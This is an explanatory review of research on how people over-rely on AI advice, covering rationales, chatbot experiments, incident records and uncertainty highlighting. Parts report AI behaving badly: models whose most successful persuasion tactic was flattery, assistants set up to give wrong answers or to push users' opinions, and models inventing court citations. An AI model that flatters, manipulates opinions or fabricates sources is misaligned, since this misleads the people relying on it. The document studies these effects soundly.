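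The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The first draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that screeners with either kind of AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission. When GPT-4 recommended failing one on factual criteria, a rationale made no difference to how often screeners agreed. On criteria that called for judgement, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The draft also used mouse-tracking data, which showed that when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. This is a hopeful sign, since it could mean that reading the reasons prompted scrutiny, but people who already doubted a recommendation may simply have clicked more.

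The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), compared the quality of the decisions and found that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it. Rationales increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions more than the bare recommendation did. Screeners seemed to take a persuasive and consistent rationale as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

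The latest version is more critical. It concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, as quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. With a rationale, screeners were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. They therefore rejected more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also overrode fewer of the AI's mistakes. Wright gives no figures for these effects.

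All three versions report that rationales increase agreement, at least for some of the criteria. Only the last reports that they cancel the benefit of the recommendation, so that claim deserves less confidence. "Wrong" in this study means that the expert panel disagreed, and nobody yet knows which submissions would have succeeded. Scoring every condition against the same panel makes the comparison fair, but a panel may undervalue unusual ideas.

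The pull towards rejection may arise because a rationale for failing a submission needs to name only one serious flaw, which a screener can quickly accept as enough, while a rationale for passing has to cover every criterion. A wrong rejection is also less likely to be corrected, because judges in the next round will look again at a submission that passes, but probably nobody will recheck one that fails.

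### Readers who know the subject

People who know a subject can compare a rationale with what they know. Xu and colleagues tested this with 153 primary care physicians, whose task was harder than the lay people's. The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs.

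Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7. Clinicians had the highest average with the prediction alone, which Zewe reports as their best result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed in any format.

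In an interview with Zewe, Xu said that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence for it. The accuracy of a group that is right 11.5% of the time can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. And a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without lowering her score. In the lay task, anyone who switched to a wrong label had been right before, so the switch always lowered their score.

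A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right on some photographs where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. Deference was more common among students than physicians, and among participants with little expertise in skin conditions.

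This measure also has a weakness. Each person saw only two or three wrong answers from the AI, so someone who would have got those photographs wrong anyway would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI. People who are worse at the task are more likely to be misclassified this way, which explains part of why deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

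The written reasons made physicians' confidence match their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or refer the patient, even if the reasons don't improve the diagnosis. But the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's answer and reasons came before their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, calls this a weak point in the protection that expertise gives.

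Specialists can also gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. (The score is the average of the share of cancers they recognised and the share of harmless cases they cleared.) The improvement was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

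Expertise made no such difference in the MIT Solve study, whose first draft reported similar effects among 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which doesn't guarantee knowledge of the health problems in the submissions. The criteria probably matter too. A dermatologist can check a claim about a mole's border by looking at the mole, but a screener who reads that an idea isn't innovative enough has no similar fact to check the claim against, even if she has years of experience in the field.

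### One diagnosis, a list or the steps

The form of the reasons also affects what readers do with them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their answers. One group worked alone. The other three received output from GPT-4. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (63 words on average), another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (209 words), and the third saw step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis (189 words).

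| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis when its explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the group given step-by-step reasons did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone, and it also did better than the other two groups. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors.

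Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this explanation. Radiologists who read the steps gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. If the steps helped, they may have done so by persuading radiologists to accept right diagnoses, which is useful but doesn't help them catch errors.

Unlike in the skin study, the recommendations also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it generated step-by-step reasons and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists who copied every answer would have scored five percentage points higher with the steps, and the actual difference was about seven. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for the steps. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.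 They point out that this also removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, and 63% of the time when its explanation was right. This is surprising because doctors routinely list several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon, so a list might be expected to make them more critical. Perhaps readers assume that somebody has already weighed the alternatives on the list. The comparison with the other formats is rough, however, because GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in this format and on only four or five in the others. Radiologists might also have made some of the same mistakes without any help.

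Li and colleagues found that choosing which reasons to show can improve people's decisions. After their first experiment, they built a program that used earlier participants' responses to predict how each of GPT-4's analyses would affect a person's decision. For each new case, it selected the analyses most likely to lead the person to rely on the AI appropriately. People who saw this selection read fewer analyses, made significantly more accurate decisions and accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who received the analyses in other ways. GPT-4 had written all the analyses, so written reasons don't necessarily increase agreement with right and wrong advice alike. But the method needs a fixed set of features and data on how people responded to the text about each one, and neither is available when a charity manager asks a chatbot about tenancy law.

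### From a rationale to a long document

These experiments suggest that if the manager's report includes reasons for recommending a fixed-term tenancy, she will be more inclined to accept the recommendation, whether or not it is good. The same tendency appeared in judgments about moles, exam results and funding decisions, and it was strongest where readers couldn't test the reasons. Applying this finding to a long report is an inference, because a rationale beside a fixed choice differs from a document in several ways.

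These experiments scored people's final decisions, so the results don't show whether people believed the individual statements in a rationale. A reader who correctly rejects the label "melanoma" may still believe something false about what an irregular border means. In a two-page report, such statements can matter as much as the recommendation. For example, the manager may decide against a fixed-term tenancy and still copy the wrong notice period into her contract.

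The experiments also provide almost no information about omissions. Li and colleagues used text that left out the evidence against each prediction, but they didn't test whether readers noticed.

Participants could also see the case itself, whether a photograph, profile, scan or submission, so they could form some view of it without reading the reasons. The manager can't do that on most points, which might make her more dependent on the text than the lay people who judged moles. But a report with 20 claims gives her 20 chances to notice something wrong, and one obvious mistake could make her doubt the rest. The outputs in these studies were at most a few hundred words long, so the studies can't show which effect is larger.

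In the experiments with moles and with the random forest's predictions, one program chose the answer and a language model then wrote a justification for it, even when it was wrong. A chatbot normally generates both the answer and the reasons, and if the reasons come first, a wrong answer is more likely to come with wrong reasons. In the radiology cases, GPT-4 sometimes combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation when it gave a single diagnosis or a list, but never when it gave step-by-step reasons. Wrong reasons may make the error easier for a knowledgeable reader to find, because there is a false step to notice, but a reader without that knowledge may only see that the reasons fit the answer.

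The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and people may respond differently to newer ones. If an AI were right on 95% of photographs and lay people responded as they did in the skin study, written reasons would raise their accuracy by 0.95 × 4.8 − 0.05 × 6.5 = 4.2 points over the answer alone, but people would also accept more of the AI's remaining errors.

A more direct test would keep the claims the same and change only their form. One group could receive 20 short answers to 20 questions about letting a flat, and another the same answers, including the same mistakes, as a continuous report. Researchers could count how many mistakes each group accepted. They could also leave the gas inspection out of both versions and ask people afterwards what a landlord has to do.

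## How people use full chatbot answers, in experiments and at work

In the experiments on written rationales, participants saw the AI's recommendation without asking for it. A chatbot user first decides whether to ask, then reads a full answer with reasons and writes their own answer. Two teams reported experiments on this kind of use in 2026, and both deliberately made much of the advice wrong.

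### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from giving a tool a limited job, as a driver does with satellite navigation. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors. But in their experiments they measure how often people adopt wrong answers, which are commission errors, so the results are also evidence about automation bias.

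The participants solved seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes a little thought. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

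| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The lower two rows include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

The 79.8% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the advice. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Having a misleading chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, it lowered accuracy on these by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By this rough estimate, for every 80 times that people followed wrong advice, they would have been right without it about 27 times and would probably have been wrong anyway the other 53.

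Access to the chatbot also helped on average. With advice that was wrong half the time, people got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% without the chatbot. Assuming people would respond the same way to a chatbot of any quality, access would lower their accuracy only if the chatbot got fewer than about 36% of puzzles right.

People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3%. Those who got more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. Both groups were too confident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it. People who said they trusted AI followed more of the wrong advice, and people who did well on a short intelligence test followed less.

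### A countdown, and money with feedback

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments to see whether circumstances change this behaviour. In the second, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People followed wrong advice about as often with the countdown (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but they followed right advice less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before typing it in. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the countdown made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

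About a third of these participants used the chatbot once or not at all, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether its advice would have been right. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy under the countdown was 71.3% when the advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Averages over all participants therefore understate how much regular users' accuracy depended on the quality of the advice.

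In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. After each puzzle they also learned whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
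| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows are encouraging because participants rejected more of the wrong advice and accepted more of the right advice. Hedged wording, by contrast, tended to make people reject right and wrong advice alike.

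The third row makes the result harder to interpret. The bonus and feedback made people much better at solving the puzzles unaided, so they were more likely to know the right answer when the chatbot gave a wrong one. People who received them did about 19 points worse with a misleading chatbot than unaided, while the other group did about 12 points worse. This difference could be due to chance, because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided. But there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, even though people followed less of it.

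The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since everyone received both or neither. Feedback may have mattered more, because it let people discover that the chatbot was often wrong.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted a misleading chatbot followed its wrong advice 73.2% of the time. They rejected the advice and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

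### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline to answer when they are in doubt. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

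The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. The researchers asked about details too minor to appear much in online text, and the model got nearly all of the questions wrong. They chose such details to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as the explanation for a fall in "I don't know" answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored AI answers instead. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult the stored answers declined 3%.

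The last three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request, payment rule stated once** | | | | |
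| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| **Advice on request, payment reminder at every question** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| **Automatic advice, payment reminder at every question** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people with AI more careful. In the middle experiment, they consulted the model on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with money and 5.27 without it, and they got more answers right with money. They also declined more often, but so did people without AI, so the gap between the groups was 30 points without money and 33 points with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

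The participants with AI had good reason to decline to answer far more often than they did. In the middle experiment, with money at stake, they got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI.

People with AI got far fewer questions right than people without it, so some of them must have given up a right answer or never tried to recall one. If they had used the model's answers only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would have got at least as many right.

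Confidence changed even more than accuracy. In the first experiment with payments, participants who had neither AI nor a payment reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Participants with AI but no payment reported an average of 75.9 and were right 10% of the time.

Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, but that this looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". The comparison is not quite fair, because research on partial movement mostly uses numerical estimates, and people can't move partway between two hairstyles. Many participants probably also had no answer of their own to defend.

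### Whether it was reasonable to follow the advice

The participants may have acted sensibly on what they knew. Someone who has often received right answers from chatbots has some reason to expect another. The researchers had picked questions this model fails on, without telling the participants, and gave them no feedback during the task.

Suppose a participant thinks a film team's uniform could be any of five colours. She is 60% sure it was red and gives each of the other four colours a 10% chance. She also believes that the chatbot is right on 80% of such questions and that its errors fall evenly on the four wrong colours, 5% on each. It answers "blue". She can compare the ways this could have happened:

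- The uniform was blue, and the chatbot is right: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- The uniform was red, and the chatbot is wrong: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03
- The uniform was one of the other three colours, and the chatbot is wrong: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

The chance that it was blue is 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64%, so she should switch to blue even though she was fairly sure of red. In this example, she should keep her own answer only if she was more than 80% sure of it. If she had no idea of the colour beforehand, she should now be 80% sure that it was blue, close to the average confidence of 75.9 that participants with AI reported.

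Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If participants believed the chatbot was usually right, that could therefore explain all three results: the high confidence, the lost right answers and the missing "I don't know" answers. Their mistake would then be overestimating how good this model was at these questions.

That estimate would have been less wrong for some newer models. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore do not show how often people receive wrong advice in ordinary use, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiments also did not test whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right, which would be much less of a problem.

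Shaw and Nave make a similar concession, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" because a statistically better system may deserve deference. But the objection is weaker against their experiments, since anyone could check the chatbot's answers without outside help. For example, if the pen costs 20p, the notebook costs £2.20 and the total is £2.40, which is too much. A person who remembers a uniform as red can't check that memory in the same way.

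People who had a bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people who had neither, so many of the others could probably have caught more errors. It is less clear that they should have. An unpaid participant loses nothing by getting a puzzle wrong, so by the checking rule even a few seconds of effort may not be worth it to her. Failing to check does more harm when she answers on behalf of a client or an employer.

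### Learning that an assistant is wrong

Believing that a chatbot is usually right does little lasting harm if people drop the belief once the chatbot starts making errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. In four experiments, people answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or argued for each half the time. The fifth question measured how persuasive the model was after this record.

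| | Persuaded by a model with a perfect record | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People quickly adjusted how much they relied on a model when they received feedback, but its record made no reliable difference otherwise. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors, which suggests that they already had a favourable opinion of chatbots.

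People had little chance of noticing errors on their own, because the researchers had chosen hard questions. In a trial run, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Someone who knows a subject well might learn to distrust a bad adviser without being told which answers were wrong. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject, and they may never find out whether it was right. If the charity manager's report gives the wrong notice period, she may find out only when a tenant challenges her, perhaps years later.

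Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with a one-line statement of which answer was correct, which is about as close to a single prediction as a chatbot's advice can get. Conversations persuaded people substantially more often but did little to help them tell true claims from false ones, because models arguing for the truth had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The models' most successful tactic was flattery.

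### What users report and what they type

People at work are responsible for what they produce, unlike a laboratory participant asked about the price of a pen. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

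This fits the idea that trust leads people to skip checks, but the survey can't establish that it does, because an easy task could both give workers confidence in the AI and require little thought. Workers also can't recall errors they never noticed, so one who accepted a wrong figure may sincerely say that she checked her work carefully. Shaw and Nave's participants also judged their own performance poorly, as they were just as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

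Records of conversations don't depend on people remembering what they did. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* (2026) compares 1,209 conversations in which its model Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a working program, with 8,621 in which it did not. In the conversations with artifacts, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), to check facts (by 3.7 points) or to ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). Anthropic finds this noteworthy because Claude performs worst on the most complex tasks. One explanation it considers is that users may see no need to question a product that looks polished and functional.

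With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain the differences, but other causes could. People who ask for a program want different things from people who ask about a symptom, and they may also check the answer outside the chat. Running a program and finding that it works is a better test than asking for an explanation, but that test doesn't appear in the conversation. The index therefore shows that users question finished products less within the chat, but not that they check them less overall.

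A more informative comparison would give similar users the same content, either as an artifact or as plain chat text, and follow the work until they had finished with it.

### Invented citations and reported incidents

Errors at work sometimes become public. In a 2023 case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases generated by a language model. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions about such filings in a public database.

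These cases are unusually clear examples of automation bias because checking is so cheap. A lawyer can look up a citation in a couple of minutes, which costs about £7 if her time costs £200 an hour. If there is a 1% chance that the case doesn't exist, and citing it would cost her £5,000 in penalties and lost business, the check saves her £50 on average. She also can't say that she lacked the knowledge to verify the answer, as the charity manager could.

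The number of cases is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with AI and checked properly. The count also depends on which errors people discover. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up citations, and a case that doesn't exist is easy to expose. A real case that the model has described slightly wrongly is harder to spot, and people may never notice that it left out a helpful precedent.

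Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They used three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to identify which of 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it this way. The number of these incidents rose over the decade as more people used AI, and they remained a steady part of the total.

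This analysis covers every kind of AI, so it can't show that chatbots cause more overreliance than earlier systems did. Successful uses don't appear in an incident database, and which failures appear depends partly on what interests journalists. The labels are also uncertain because, although one of the researchers validated them, models can be unreliable even at simpler judgements. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm which of their participants' answers amounted to "I don't know", but gave up because both models did it badly. Deciding from a news report whether someone's checking was "adequate" is surely harder.

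### Specialists whose notes did not change

A large field trial found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned two thirds of the patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing the specialist, which took about three and a half minutes. The chatbot, based on an OpenAI model that the researchers call GPT-4.0 mini, asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

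The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. One might expect doctors with short consultations and a ready-made diagnosis to stop thinking for themselves.

To test this, Tao and colleagues used a classifier to try to tell from the specialists' clinical notes whether a patient had used the chatbot. It did about as well as guessing. They also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

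The result counts against the idea that specialists pasted in large parts of the reports, because a program would probably have detected the model's style in their notes. It is much weaker evidence about whether they accepted individual errors. If one report in 20 contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists accepted half of these, one note in 40 would be wrong because of the chatbot, but the two sets of notes would still look almost the same. The trial compared having a report with having none, whereas the laboratory experiments compared right advice with wrong advice.

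Other results from the trial are consistent with some influence. The specialists' notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and outright disagreed with its report in 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the part of the report. In the remaining cases, the specialist had written nothing to compare. Specialists may have agreed with the chatbot because they reached the same conclusion independently, or because they had read the report first. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 listed its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

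Tao and colleagues could have separated these explanations by adding a group of patients who used the chatbot but whose specialists did not see the report. If specialists agreed with the hidden reports as often as with the visible ones, seeing the reports had probably not influenced them.

The specialists also had the patient in the room, a source of evidence that most chatbot users lack. A doctor who reads "no fever" can take the patient's temperature. This may be why the specialists' notes did not change. If so, the result is a poor guide to how the manager will use a report about the law.

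### Questions without a right answer

All of these studies assume that an answer can be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also consult language models about life choices, creative work and ethical problems, where there is often no agreed standard. Overreliance is then harder to detect, and they think it may matter more because it can affect a person's identity and independence. Researchers can't plant an error in an answer about whether to leave a marriage, but they can measure whether an AI changes people's opinions.

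In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text as they wrote. The researchers set up the assistant to favour social media for some people and oppose it for others. People who used the assistant were more likely to argue the side it was set up to favour, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted towards that side.

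This is neither a commission error nor an omission error, because both positions are defensible. Like the renter who kept asking about fixed terms, the writers never received a recommendation they could reject. A suggested phrase seems to be about wording, so a writer may accept it because it reads well and adopt its opinion too.

How worrying this is depends on why the opinions changed. The writers may have learned from good arguments that were new to them. They may also have come to believe a view because they had just written in favour of it. A survey immediately after the task can't show how long the change lasts. A shift in one writer's opinion about social media may be harmless, but an assistant with millions of users could push many of them the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they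 had stopped using it.

The manager faces a question of this kind once she has settled the legal points. She must decide whether the charity should let the flat at the market rent or for less to someone in need, and she won't find the answer in official guidance. If she drafts her proposal to the trustees with an assistant that keeps suggesting phrases about maximising income, she may come to favour the market rent, and she could check every fact in the proposal without finding out why.

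## Showing uncertainty and sources in the interface

The charity manager could choose her five checks better if her report marked doubtful claims in red or linked each sentence to the official guidance. Developers can add either feature without changing what the model writes. To test whether these features work, researchers have to measure separately how readers respond to correct and incorrect output, as with written rationales.

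### Getting a confidence signal from text

For generated text, the nearest equivalent of a classifier's score is the probability the model gave each token. An interface can colour tokens whose probability was below a threshold. For example, it could show "two" in red in "the notice period is two months" if the model gave that token a probability below 60%.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose the model would write "two months" half the time, "2 months" a quarter of the time, "at least two months" 15% of the time and a different period the remaining 10%. The interface then marks "two" in red, although 90% of the probability is on the same answer. An error can also go unmarked. If the model has wrongly written that the flat is in Scotland, it may then give the Scottish notice period with near certainty.

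Repeated sampling estimates a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and counting how many answers agree, even if their wording differs. If nine out of ten answers give a period of two months, the agreement is 90%. Another program usually has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. The count is also rough, because a model that would say "two months" 70% of the time in the long run will usually say it in five to nine of ten answers. Repeated sampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, for example because most of the web pages in its training data describe a rule that has since changed.

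Developers can test both signals against outcomes, as they would a classifier's score, but they first have to divide the text into claims and find out which are true. The signals are still somewhat useful. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, token probabilities could be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one in about three of every four pairs.

How much a red mark should worry the reader depends on how often right claims are red too:

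odds that a red claim is wrong = odds that any claim is wrong × (share of wrong claims in red / share of right claims in red)

If 3% of claims are wrong, and the interface marks in red two thirds of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, the odds that a red claim is wrong are 3/97 × 0.667/0.1 = 0.21, a probability of 17%. A reader can find two thirds of the errors by checking only the red claims, which are about 12% of the total. But about five out of six red claims will be right, so she may start to ignore the colour, as flight crews do with an alarm that is usually false.

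### Choosing a car with and without red numbers

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how people decide without any such signal. In spring 2023, they asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery service. Each of the five tasks offered two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used an ordinary search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links. The researchers put the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last task because the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

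| | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice in the first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice in the last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

In the last task, 27 of the 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them rephrased the question or looked up a single figure afterwards. The other 24 chose correctly because the tool had given them the right figures. Eleven of these had asked four or more questions, whereas most of the people who asked one question and got a wrong answer had pasted in the task. Some people therefore avoided the error by the way they searched. The two groups rated their tools almost equally reliable.

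For a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues switched to the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. They warn that these probabilities don't necessarily match accuracy, and that training a model on people's preferences can make the match worse. All 120 participants used the same tool. One group saw measurements with a token probability of 50% or less in red. A second group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw plain text.

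All three groups did well on the first two tasks, where the model was mostly right. On the third, where it was often wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who saw colours and began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, compared with 15 of 31 in the third.

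That is a large improvement for such a simple feature, though about half of these participants still didn't follow up on answers marked in red. The conditions were also close to ideal. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task, so red usually meant an error, and anyone who asked again received the right figure. In ordinary use, the second answer comes from the same model, which still lacks the same information. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate signal when checking takes one more question, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would provide such a signal.

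### Marking the code that people will change

A programmer cares more about whether she needs to change a token than about whether it was improbable. For example, when naming a variable, a model may split the probability between "total" and "sum", so whichever it picks has a low probability, but the program works with either.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of highlighting AI-generated code. One marked the tokens with the lowest probability. The other marked the tokens programmers were most likely to edit, according to a separate model of what programmers had done in similar situations. Thirty programmers worked with both kinds of highlighting and with plain code. They were more likely to edit the tokens that the second method marked, and they rated that method as more useful.

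A programmer may change code simply because it is highlighted, so more edits are not necessarily an improvement. The method also needs records of what people changed in the past. A company with thousands of programmers can collect these, but a charity manager's chatbot would need records of what housing lawyers had corrected in earlier tenancy reports.

### Less reliance, but not better reliance

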